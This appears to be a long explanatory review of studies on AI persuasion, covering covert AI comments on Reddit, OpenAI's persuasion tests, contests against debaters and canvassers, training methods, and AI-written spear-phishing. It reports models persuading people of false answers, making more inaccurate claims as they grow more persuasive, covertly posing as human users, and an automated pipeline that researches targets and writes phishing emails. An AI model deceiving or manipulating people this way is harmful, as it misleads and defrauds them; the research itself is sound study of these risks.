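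According to the abstract, users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated. But of the 34 accounts the researchers started with, Ho reports that 21 were shadow-banned within two weeks, which hid their posts from everyone else. The experiment therefore shows that readers did not publicly challenge the remaining accounts' comments as AI-generated, but not that AI accounts can easily escape a platform's own checks.

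No peer-reviewed journal or conference has published the work, and the abstract reports only interim results from an experiment that was still running. Outsiders can't rerun the analysis because the researchers have withdrawn the data. But the researchers registered their plan in advance and measured success by deltas, which other users award publicly. The abstract is reasonable evidence that AI comments can win deltas on a real forum, probably more often than the average human comment does, but it can't support precise claims such as "six times as persuasive" or "better than 99% of users".

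### OpenAI's offline test on the same forum

The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had already used their forum's posts to study persuasion without experimenting on people who hadn't consented. OpenAI took existing posts, collected persuasive human replies to them, and had its models write their own replies. Human evaluators then read each post with a reply and rated the reply's persuasiveness from 1 to 5, for a total of 3,000 ratings.

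OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), the safety report for its first full reasoning model, defines the resulting percentile as the probability that a random model reply is rated higher than a random human reply. Ars Technica, in *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*, put GPT-3.5 (2022) at the 38th percentile, o1-mini (September 2024) at the 77th, and the full o1 in the high 80s. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* gives the latest of these results, placing o3-mini, a small reasoning model from January 2025, between the 80th and 90th percentiles, along with GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI would have called a result far above the 95th percentile clearly superhuman.

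OpenAI's measure compares replies rather than people, so the headline about 82% of users is a misreading. Suppose every human writer gets a rating of 3 for 82% of their replies and 5 for the other 18%, while a model always gets 4. The model wins 82% of the comparisons, but it has a higher average rating than every human writer, since each of them averages 3.36. The Zurich percentiles rank a model against individual users, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's.

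OpenAI's test has a more demanding baseline in one respect, because OpenAI used replies it considered persuasive, whereas the Zurich baseline includes comments of every quality. But the evaluators were outsiders who judged whether an argument looked persuasive, not whether it had changed their own minds. The test also covered only a single written reply, which the original poster had no chance to answer.

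OpenAI rated both o1 and o3-mini as a "medium" persuasion risk, with human-level ability but no advantage over top human writers. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), published a month after the o3-mini results, omitted the ChangeMyView test. The two remaining persuasion tests were simulated games in which one AI model manipulates another, so neither had a human baseline. OpenAI said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion because real influence also depends on personalization, distribution at scale and repeated exposure over time.

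In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities the company measures and what safeguards they require. Persuasion had been one of four tracked categories in the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The new version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement capabilities. A tracked risk must now be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

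OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) does not specify which of these criteria persuasion fails. It says OpenAI will instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that the wider changes to the framework divided safety experts. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, singled out the removal of persuasion as unacceptable. OpenAI still promised to publish its findings under the framework with each major model, but those findings no longer had to include a comparison with human persuaders.

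## Frontier models against champion debaters and professional canvassers

The most skilled persuaders in the experiments so far were Reddit users with a record of winning deltas. Competitive debaters and professional canvassers, who talk to strangers on behalf of campaigns and charities, set a higher baseline. In 2021, a system built for debating was still worse than expert debaters. By 2026, language models changed people's views more than debating champions did, at least in typed conversations. Much of the models' lead seems to come from how much they could write in the time available.

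### Two earlier contests with expert debaters

IBM built Project Debater to debate people live. It searched 400 million newspaper articles and Wikipedia pages to find material for its opening statements and rebuttals. According to Nature Asia, people who read transcripts without knowing who had produced them rated its opening statements below only those of expert debaters, but the system had yet to win a debate. Noam Slonim of IBM said in Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* that across 80 topics, its results were "somewhat inferior on average" to those of expert debaters.

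In its best-known contest, in San Francisco in 2019, Project Debater argued for subsidizing preschools against Harish Natarajan, a former world championship finalist. The share of the audience in favor of subsidies fell from 79% to 62%, while the share against rose from 13% to 30%. The starting split helped Natarajan, because he had far more people to win over. Although the audience moved toward his side, 58% thought that the machine had done more to enrich their knowledge, and only 20% thought that he had.

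*This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models behind the Reddit comments, against 20 experienced human debaters. Llama took part in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which one side argues for a motion and the other against it. Each debate had six turns. Five independent raters then read an anonymized copy of each debate, picked a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities. Llama won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters on average score. It generally scored higher than people on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but no higher on most measures of substance, including evidence, originality and how convincing its case was.

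A win rate of 51.2% would be 256 of 500 individual verdicts. The 95% interval is about 4 points either way if the verdicts on each debate are independent, and about 10 points if the five raters always agree. Llama therefore showed no detectable difference from experienced debaters, although a moderate advantage for either side remains possible. Sixth place is also a rough estimate, since each person took part in only about five debates.

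### How the 2026 experiments worked

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared newer models with five groups of people. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Their four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. The researchers registered their plans for all four in advance. In November 2026 they revised the paper and gave it a narrower title, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.

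The first three experiments were about ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or legalize assisted dying. Each persuadee rated their agreement with a policy on a 0–100 scale. The software then randomly assigned them to a human persuader, an AI persuader, or a control conversation with GPT-4o about something unrelated to politics. The two parties typed in turn, for at most ten turns, and the persuadee could leave after the second. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was a person or an AI. Afterwards, they rated their agreement again.

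A persuader's effect is the difference between this final rating and the control group's, adjusted for people's starting ratings. If two similar groups finish at 50 after the control conversation and 58 after talking to a debater, the debater's effect is 8 percentage points (pp).

Unlike those in the Oxford-style debates, the persuaders did not debate each other, so only the persuadee, and no expert opponent, could challenge a weak claim. An AI "beat" the debaters if it shifted its persuadees further than the debaters shifted theirs.

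The AI persuaders were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the policy conversations, they were instructed to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in a large 2025 study covered in the next section.

### Who the human persuaders were

The first group was 132 random laypeople from Prolific, chosen to be representative of the UK. They earned £12 an hour, with a £10 bonus for the top tenth, and had no preparation or practice. This group is close to the lay baseline in earlier experiments.

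To find the best lay persuaders, the researchers held a tournament in which 1,154 people had 9,475 conversations over three weeks. The most persuasive advanced through four rounds, and 87 of roughly the top tenth took part in the first experiment. They had four days' notice and about three hours of practice, all from the tournament. They earned £24 an hour and competed for prizes of £250 to £1,000. They also received £15 per conversation multiplied by their persuasiveness relative to the AI, so someone 60% as persuasive as the AI would get £9.

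The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. They voted on which policy positions to argue for, and every other group had to argue for the same ones. Each debater had three weeks' notice, did about eight hours of research paid at £30 an hour, and held about five practice conversations. They were offered the same prizes and bonus per conversation as the selected laypeople.

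For the second experiment, 43 of these debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions. They used a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. The tool also showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the persuadee, and what the AI would have written at any point in them. By the end, they had done about 16 hours of paid preparation and held about 25 conversations.

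The third experiment used 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers. They earned £140 an hour, competed for the same prizes and saw the policy questions a week ahead, but they had no paid preparation or practice on the platform.

| Human group | Number of persuaders | Their effect over control (pp) | AI's lead over them (pp, 95% interval) |
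|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Coached debaters | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The AI exceeded every human baseline. Its lead over random laypeople was almost twice its lead over the debaters, so a study that recruited only random laypeople would have overstated its lead over skilled people. The canvassers did about as well as the selected laypeople despite having far more experience. Canvassing skill may transfer only partly to typed chat, which would make the canvassers a weaker test of expert persuasion than their experience suggests.

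### Why the lead over debaters is sometimes 4.6 and sometimes 6.0

The paper gives two figures for the AI's lead over the elite debaters because it uses two different averages for the AI. The 4.6-point lead uses the AI conversations from the first three experiments combined, in which the AI's effect was 12.9 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters. The 6.0-point lead uses only the AI conversations from the first experiment, in which the AI's effect was about 14.3 points.

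The larger figure is the more direct comparison, because the software randomly assigned persuadees between those debaters and that AI. The coached debaters' figure of 4.1 also uses only the AI in their own experiment, so it should be compared with 6.0. On that basis the gap narrowed by 1.9 points after coaching. The debaters improved by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, and most of the remaining difference seems to come from a slightly lower AI score in the second experiment. For the canvassers, the averaging probably has the opposite effect and overstates the AI's lead. The averages imply that the AI did less well in the third experiment than in the first two, which would make its lead within that experiment somewhat smaller than 5.9.

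### Whether any individual beat the AI

An average can hide a few exceptional people, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments. This produced 318 estimates, because returning debaters have one from before coaching and one from after. The highest was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, which is below the AI's average of 13.9 points.

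These estimates are adjusted towards the average of each person's group, because a few easily persuaded partners could otherwise make an ordinary persuader look exceptional. The adjustment is strong because the elite debaters had only about 18 conversations each and the random laypeople about eight. Without it, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's, whereas chance would have produced about 16 if every person had been exactly as persuasive as the AI.

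The data therefore give no good reason to think that anyone in the sample was more persuasive than the AI. They are less informative about how much the best people differ from one another. The statistical analysis showed no measurable variation among the elite debaters, which may mean that they were equally persuasive in this format or that 18 conversations are too few to tell them apart.

The AI also led on all ten policy questions, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed more with the policy. It was 8.7 points for those a quarter of the way up the range of initial agreement and 3.7 points for those three quarters of the way up. This may be partly because people who already agree have less room to move towards 100.

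### Slowing the AI down

In the first experiment, the debaters took about a minute and a half to write each reply of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether this difference explained the AI's lead, the researchers added a constrained version of the AI to the second experiment.

They first made it wait before replying, by a random time that averaged about 92 seconds. They also told it to write messages as short as the debaters'. The models followed this instruction only loosely, and some kept writing too much while others wrote too little, so the researchers reset the requested length each day using

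$$\ell_t=\frac{\bar E-p_t\bar M_t}{1-p_t}$$

Here *Ē* is the target length of 51 words, *M̄ₜ* is the model's average so far, and *pₜ* is the share of its conversations already collected. If a model has averaged 60 words halfway through, the formula gives (51 − 0.5 × 60) / 0.5 = 42. The researchers would then ask for 42 words from that point on, which would bring the overall average back to 51. The constrained AI ended up writing about 55 words per message.

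With both limits in place, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to 1.6. This is stronger evidence of a match than most non-significant results because the interval excludes a lead of 2 points or more for either side. The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI in the same experiment.

Random assignment provides strong evidence that the limits caused the drop. But the researchers imposed the length limit and the delay together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of shorter messages from that of slower ones. Someone who waits a minute and a half for each reply might lose interest regardless of its content.

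### Facts per conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues think that the AI gained its lead by fitting more facts into a conversation. They used software to count the verifiable claims in each conversation and check them by web search. The unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation and the constrained AI about 12. Across the groups of people and versions of the AI, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in the average effect (*R*² = 0.89). This is a much weaker result than explaining 89% of the variation between individual persuadees.

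Persuadees' ratings fit this account. Limiting the AI lowered their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each. Their ratings of how well it understood them and how enjoyable it was fell by only 6 or 7 points, and it seemed more human. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was small and no longer significant.

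All of this evidence about claims is correlational, because the researchers did not randomly assign the number of claims. Conversations with more claims also had longer messages and probably gave a stronger impression of expertise, and either difference could explain some of the persuasion. A direct test would compare messages of the same length with different numbers of claims.

The comparison between the coached debaters and the constrained AI also fits the account badly. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies they went from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The constrained AI made about 12 and was no more persuasive. The debaters must have persuaded more with each claim, perhaps by choosing better ones or connecting them to what the persuadee had just written. Similarly, the audience in San Francisco credited Project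 Debater with more information but moved towards Natarajan's position. The number of facts may therefore explain why an unrestricted model does better than a restricted one without fully explaining what makes a good human persuader effective.

Whether a claim was true had little effect on how persuasive it was. This is consistent with the earlier quiz experiment, in which Claude persuaded people of false answers as well as true ones. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. An AI could therefore keep most of its advantage while giving people less accurate information than a human campaigner would.

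### Which comparison is fair

There is a good case for treating the unconstrained result as the main one, including for a government estimating what an AI could do to public opinion in text conversations. Someone using an AI to campaign or deceive would have no reason to impose the 92-second delay, and the ability to find and write 300 relevant words in a second is part of what makes the AI useful. Persuadees could also leave after two turns if they found the long messages tiresome.

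The case for the constrained comparison is that it addresses a different question, whether AI can argue better than people. If the two sides write different amounts, the result mixes the quality of an argument with its quantity. When both sides wrote similar amounts, the AI did no better than the strongest human group. This agrees with the Oxford-style debates, in which raters found the substance of Llama's arguments on a par with that of experienced debaters.

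Neither version treats the two sides quite equally. The website disabled copying and pasting, to stop people from submitting AI-generated text, and human persuaders couldn't type while waiting for a reply. A debater who had spent eight hours on research could otherwise have brought a file of prepared paragraphs and sent far more than 54 words at a time, so some of the throughput gap comes from the rules of the experiment. The constrained AI had handicaps too. Unlike people, it didn't use its delay to think, and its instructions kept it to an information-heavy strategy, which may not be the best one for short messages.

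The average-author version of the imitation ceiling fails in both comparisons. Even when limited to human length and speed, the AI was about as persuasive as coached champions, whose effect was twice that of random laypeople. The best-author version fails only if writing more and faster counts as part of persuasive skill. The experiment provides no evidence that the models found better arguments than the best human persuaders could, and no evidence against a best-combination ceiling.

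### Donations, and how long the effects lasted

People can change a survey answer without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment tested whether the AI could persuade them to give away money. Participants talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI's instructions were to explain concretely what a donation would achieve.

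The AI raised 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than the canvassers did, or nearly 15 pence more per person. The first version of the paper put the lead at 10.8 points. It also described the AI as almost three times as effective, because donations were 17.2 points above the control group after a conversation with the AI and 6.4 points above it after one with a canvasser. That ratio is much less certain than the lead, because the interval for the canvassers ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points, and dividing by a number that could be close to zero can give almost any multiple.

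The people being persuaded rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven kinds of persuasion the researchers asked about, including six that the AI's instructions did not mention. The largest difference was in helping people form a concrete plan to give. The donation result extends the AI's advantage from opinions to behaviour, but the sum was small and the money was a bonus from the researchers, whereas canvassers normally have to ask for people's own money.

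In September 2026, the researchers invited everyone back for a follow-up survey that they had not preregistered. For the policy questions, a median of ten months had passed since the first two experiments and five since the third. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The effects of human persuaders had also faded substantially. With only 1.9 points left, the AI could not have a large lead over human persuaders unless they had moved opinion in the wrong direction. When the donation participants received another £1 bonus after about four and a half months, the researchers detected no remaining effect on giving.

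The follow-up makes the original figures a poor guide to lasting influence from a single conversation, though a short-lived change can still matter just before a vote or a purchase. Hackenburg and colleagues do not know whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect, and they note that people may talk to an AI many times.

### What the setting left out

All of the conversations were typed exchanges with strangers. Rapport and standing might help a human persuader more in a courtroom or a face-to-face negotiation, and people may trust a friend or a doctor more than an unknown chat partner. The researchers cite two earlier studies that give some reason to doubt that speech would make much difference, though neither compared an AI with a person. One found that video was only slightly more persuasive than text for political messages, and the other found that attentive listening did not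 make video conversations more persuasive.

The persuadees were also paid to take part, which removed a canvasser's usual task of "getting hold of someone's attention". Simon argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that this is harder than persuading people once they are listening. Tadepalli makes a similar point in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), citing a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that used chatbots to canvass voters by text message and got replies from only 1.7% of the people it targeted. Tadepalli also notes that Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements but did worse than the polls had predicted.

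The advertisements are weak evidence about conversational AI because viewers cannot reply to them and many other things affect elections. The reply rate is more relevant because it measures how often messages start a conversation, a step the experiments skipped. But without a comparable rate for messages from human canvassers, it doesn't show whether AI is any worse than people at this.

Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whom Simon cites, estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. An AI conversation itself costs very little, but a campaign still has to pay to reach the voter, so the total saving is only between a quarter and about a half.

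## Whether copying persuasive people or rewarding persuasion works better

The models that beat the debaters were finished products, so those contests cannot show which part of their training made them persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had already tested this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*. They trained some models to copy successful conversations and had others choose each reply by its predicted effect on the person they were talking to. Choosing replies by predicted effect made the models more persuasive, while copying made little or no difference.

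### How the experiments worked

The three studies ran between December 2024 and May 2025 and recruited 42,357 UK adults through Prolific, or 76,977 participants counting repeat participation. The typed conversations, 0–100 agreement ratings and control-group comparison worked much as in the later experiments with debaters.

The studies covered 707 positions and 19 models, from very small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were then among the largest from OpenAI and xAI. None of the persuaders was human, so the results compare the methods only with one another, not with people.

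The training data for the second study came from conversations in the first. To copy persuasive people, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning on 9,270 highly persuasive conversations. To reward persuasion, they trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations as a reward model that predicts how far a persuadee would move. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 candidate replies and the reward model picked one. This is best-of-n selection rather than reinforcement learning, because the persuading model did not change.

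Hackenburg and colleagues tried both methods, separately and together, on two versions of Llama 3.1, one with 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and one with 405 billion.

| Method | Effect of Llama 8B (pp, 95% interval) | Effect of Llama 405B (pp, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No persuasion training | 5.9 (5.1 to 6.8) | 7.6 (6.9 to 8.4) |
| Copying | 6.7 (5.9 to 7.6) | 7.8 (7.1 to 8.5) |
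| Selection by reward model | 9.0 (8.1 to 9.9) | 9.8 (9.0 to 10.5) |
| Both | 9.1 (8.2 to 10.0) | 9.9 (9.2 to 10.7) |

Across the two models, selection added 2.32 points (1.89 to 2.75) and copying added 0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69). The interval for copying rules out a large average benefit.

The small Llama was more persuasive when a version of GPT-4o chose its replies than the large Llama was without this selection, although the large one used about 50 times as much computation in pretraining. A University of Oxford press release quotes Hackenburg as saying that very small models can be "fine-tuned" to be as persuasive as massive ones. But fine-tuning the small Llama on persuasive conversations brought it only to 6.7 points, and the larger gain required GPT-4o to choose its replies. The researchers did not test whether a small reward model could choose replies as well.

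### How the gain compares with size, instructions and personal data

| Change | Effect on persuasion (pp, 95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Selection by reward model, Llama models | +2.32 (1.89 to 2.75) |
| Selection by reward model, proprietary models | +0.63 (0.21 to 1.05) |
| Copying successful conversations, Llama models | +0.26 (−0.17 to 0.69) |
| Ten times as much pretraining computation | +1.59 (1.07 to 2.13) |
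| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with "be as persuasive as you can" | +2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Personal data about the persuadee | +0.43 (0.22 to 0.64) |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with August 2024 | +3.50 (2.91 to 4.09) |

Among open models with the same conversational training, ten times as much computation added 1.83 points. At that rate, matching the gain from selection would take nearly 20 times as much computation. The largest difference in the table is between two versions of GPT-4o that the researchers believe are about the same size. OpenAI's later training evidently made the model more persuasive, but its methods are not public, so we cannot tell from this comparison whether imitation or reward was responsible.

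Personal data had a real but small effect. The debates with GPT-4 and the Reddit experiment were both far too small to detect a benefit of half a point, so their inconclusive results on personalization are consistent with this finding.

Some instructions based on human persuasion techniques made the models less persuasive. Telling them to draw out the other person's views at length before arguing, a method called deep canvassing, lowered the persuasive effect by 1.5 points compared with the basic instruction. The drop may be due to how models carry out the technique, or how people react to a machine that uses it, rather than to a weakness of the technique.

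### Why selection helped proprietary models less

If the candidates' persuasiveness follows a roughly normal distribution, the expected gain from choosing one reply out of *n* is

$$\text{gain}\approx \rho\,\sigma\,m_n$$

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the candidates' true persuasiveness, *ρ* is the correlation between that persuasiveness and the reward model's scores, and *mₙ* is how many standard deviations the best of *n* random draws lies above the average. *mₙ* is about 1.63 for 12 candidates and 1.87 for 20. If *σ* is 3 points and *ρ* is 0.3, choosing from 12 candidates adds about 1.5 points and choosing from 20 adds about 1.7. Making the reward model more accurate or the candidates more varied would help more than adding candidates.

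This fits the explanation Hackenburg and colleagues suggest for the proprietary models. Their developers had already trained them extensively, which may have made their replies more alike and left the reward model less to choose from. The reward model also chose only among replies written under the same instructions, and a wider choice might have produced a larger gain.

### What this implies about imitation

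Choosing one of the 12 replies at random would leave a model as persuasive as before, so the improvement must come from the reward model selecting better replies. The reward model was trained on measured changes in people's opinions. This is evidence that feedback on results can improve persuasion even when copying successful examples does little.

The Llama model could already write every selected reply, so the experiment shows that selection can pick out the model's better replies, not that the model invented a new way to persuade. The experiment also didn't include an ordinary GPT-4o as the judge. If GPT-4o could have picked equally good replies without any measured results, the gain would come more from its general training than from the new feedback.

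These scores are also hard to compare with people's because the study had no human persuaders. The small Llama scored 5.9 points without selection and 9.0 with it, while the elite debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* scored 8.3. But the two studies used different issues and control conversations, so this is only a rough comparison.

### Whether the copying test was fair

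The copied conversations came from AI persuaders, so this tested copying persuasive models rather than persuasive people. The Reddit model fine-tuned on winning human comments is a closer test of copying people. It also did worse than models without such training, though other differences between the conditions could explain its score.

The quality of the examples may be a bigger problem. A conversation can end with a large change of opinion because the persuader was good or because the persuadee was easy to move. Suppose the persuader's contribution varies with a standard deviation of 3 points, and differences among persuadees add variation with a standard deviation of 20 points. The most successful tenth of conversations would have results about 35 points above average, but the persuader's contribution would be only about 0.8 points above average, so a model that copied those persuaders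 perfectly would gain very little.

The reward model learned from equally noisy results, but it had six times as many conversations. It could also learn what distinguishes a failure from a success, which a model that copies only the winners cannot. Imitation might still work for persuasion with better-chosen examples, but the comparison suggests that measured results are more useful for training a reward model than for picking examples to copy.

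The size of the persuading model is a less likely explanation, because selection worked clearly better than copying at both sizes. Selection added about 3 points to the small Llama and 2 to the large one, while copying added 0.8 and 0.2. The small model may have had more to learn from the examples, many of which came from stronger models.

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, found the opposite pattern. They showed 835 Americans short texts on ten political questions. Most of the texts came from versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama that had first been trained on conspiracy websites. Further fine-tuning on persuasive arguments increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. A final stage, which trained the model to favour whichever argument in a pair had moved readers more, added only 0.03.

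The group sizes imply a 95% interval of about −0.18 to 0.24 for that last stage, so the stage could have had most of the benefit of the fine-tuning without the experiment detecting it. The pairs also came from the same collection of arguments as the fine-tuning examples, which left less for the model to learn. Some of the gain from copying may have come from undoing the damage that training on conspiracy websites had done to the comparison model's writing. A comparison with an ordinary Llama would have tested this.

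Another reason for caution is that GPT-4's texts did no better than neutral ones, even with personal data and instructions to persuade, whereas a single 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinion by 6.1 points in the larger study. Dalmiere and colleagues also did not register their plan in advance. Their result is some evidence that copying good arguments can improve a weak persuader, but it does not outweigh the much larger experiment on conversations.

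### More persuasion, often with less accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made. Its ratings correlated well with those of two professional fact-checkers (*r* = 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

For the Llama models, selection reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points (1.3 to 3.1). Copying raised it by 4.9 points (4.0 to 5.8) but did not significantly increase persuasion. For GPT-4o, the share was 12.5 points lower in the newer, more persuasive version than in its predecessor. When the researchers told the newer version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

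False claims do not seem to have made the models persuasive. Telling the large Llama to use made-up information increased its share of inaccurate claims by 2.5 points but did not make it significantly more persuasive. Models probably persuade by offering more information instead, and make more mistakes as they add claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion across the instructions.

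Making more claims explains only part of the gain from selection. The reward model added 1.15 claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. It presumably also favoured claims that were more relevant or better suited to the persuadee's last message. Coached debaters likewise matched a slowed-down AI while making far fewer claims.

A loss of accuracy is not inevitable either. In the third study, selection made the proprietary models 0.80 points more persuasive (0.33 to 1.26) with no detectable change in accuracy (−1.08 to 0.47). But someone who cared only about persuasion would probably accept the errors. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions, personal data and training moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 on average. These conversations contained 22.5 claims each, of which 30%,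 or about seven, were inaccurate. The averages were 5.6 claims and 16%, or about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

### Reinforcement learning against simulated listeners

Reinforcement learning could go further than selection because it changes what the persuading model writes. Several research groups trained models this way in 2026 but measured the results on other AI models.

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to persuade simulated people who had hidden reasons for resisting, such as a threat to their identity. They rewarded the model for the final decision and for progress during the conversation, which they measured as the probability that the simulated listener would say it was becoming more open to the proposal. The trained model won full agreement in 52.5% of 120 test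 scenarios, compared with 25.8% for the best model without this training and 35.8% for a model trained without the progress rewards.

Negotiation can be scored more objectively, because the value of a deal can be calculated. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained another 4-billion-parameter model on six bargaining and scheduling tasks, and it did about as well on average as GPT-5.2. As a buyer, it made opening offers below its target price 3% of the time before training and 78% after. The researchers argue that ordinary chatbot training makes models too agreeable to bargain well, so some of the gain may come from removing that habit rather than from discovering new tactics. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained 30-billion-parameter buyer scored 0.41 against a GPT-5.4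 seller, while GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 as the buyer.

These scores have no human baseline, and a tactic that works on a simulated listener may fail on a person. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that commonly used simulated listeners did not reproduce the way people's beliefs changed during conversations. Reinforcement learning can make this problem worse by rewarding tactics that exploit the simulator's weaknesses. It is unclear whether anyone has published a test comparing a persuader trained with reinforcement learning to human persuaders on real people.

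## Phishing emails written by models and by people

Phishing is fraud by message, in which the sender pretends to be someone the recipient would trust. The persuaders in the earlier experiments tried to change an opinion or raise money for a charity, whereas a phisher tries to get someone to take a harmful step, such as typing a password into a fake website. Most phishers send one email to many people, but in spear phishing the attacker writes to a particular person using information about them. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry estimate that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but plays a part in 66% of data breaches.

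### What a click rate measures

Researchers usually compare phishing emails by their click rate, the share of recipients who click the link in a harmless imitation. Clicks are better evidence than opinions about whether an email looks convincing, because they show what people actually did. Some studies, such as *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), still collect opinions because sending personalized phishing emails to real targets raises ethical problems.

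A click is only the first step of a fraud. The person might then enter a password, or might notice the trick and report it. Click rates also depend on who the recipients are, whether anyone has warned them, and whether a spam filter stops the email. An email with a 10% click rate in one workplace may be better than one with a 50% click rate in another. To find out whether a model or a person writes better phishing emails, researchers have to send both kinds to similar people in the same study.

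### The first tests, in 2023

IBM's X-Force Red, a team of professional hackers who test companies' security, wrote one phishing email and had ChatGPT write another. According to SecurityWeek, 800 employees of a healthcare company received each email. ABA Banking Journal (2023) reports that 14% clicked the link in the human email and 11% the link in ChatGPT's, and that employees more often reported ChatGPT's email as phishing.

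Even with 800 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the human lead runs from about −0.2 to 6.2 percentage points, so the test did not quite establish a difference. It also compared only one human-written email with one model-written email. A different pair by the same writers might have given a different result, even with more recipients.

Heiding and colleagues found a much larger human advantage in *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023). According to the summary by Czybik and colleagues, GPT-4's emails in this study of 112 people had click rates of up to 44%, while emails that people designed with expert guidelines reached 79%.

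### Four kinds of email and 101 people

A year later, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, found that phishing emails written by AI worked as well as those written by experts. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities and offered them $5 each. The participants expected marketing emails and did not know the researchers would track their clicks.

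The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. The control group received an ordinary phishing email, and a second group received one written by human experts. The third group received emails from an automated system that used GPT-4o to research each person and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the email. The fourth group's emails came from the same system, but a person checked each one and could correct it.

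The published percentages imply the counts below, from which the intervals follow:

| Email | People who clicked | Click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 3 of 26 | 12% | 4% to 29% |
| Human experts | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35% to 72% |
| Fully automated | 14 of 26 | 54% | 35% to 71% |
| Automated with human help | 14 of 25 | 56% | 37% to 73% |

The automated emails clearly did better than the control email, by 42 points, with an interval from about 20 to 65. Their difference from the experts' emails was close to zero, but the interval ran from about −28 to +27 points, so the automated emails could be far worse or far better than the experts'. Narrowing that interval to 10 points either way would take about 190 people in each group. The researchers had chosen a sample size suited to detecting large effects, which was enough for the comparison with the control email. Human help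 also made no detectable difference in groups so small that a single click moved the rate by 4 points.

The human baseline was also easier to match than the word "expert" suggests, because the experts sent the same email to everyone in their group, while the system wrote a separate one for each person. The experts might have done better if they had researched every recipient. When participants explained their decisions, about 40% of those in the two AI groups said that personalization had made them trust the email, compared with about 20% in the expert group.

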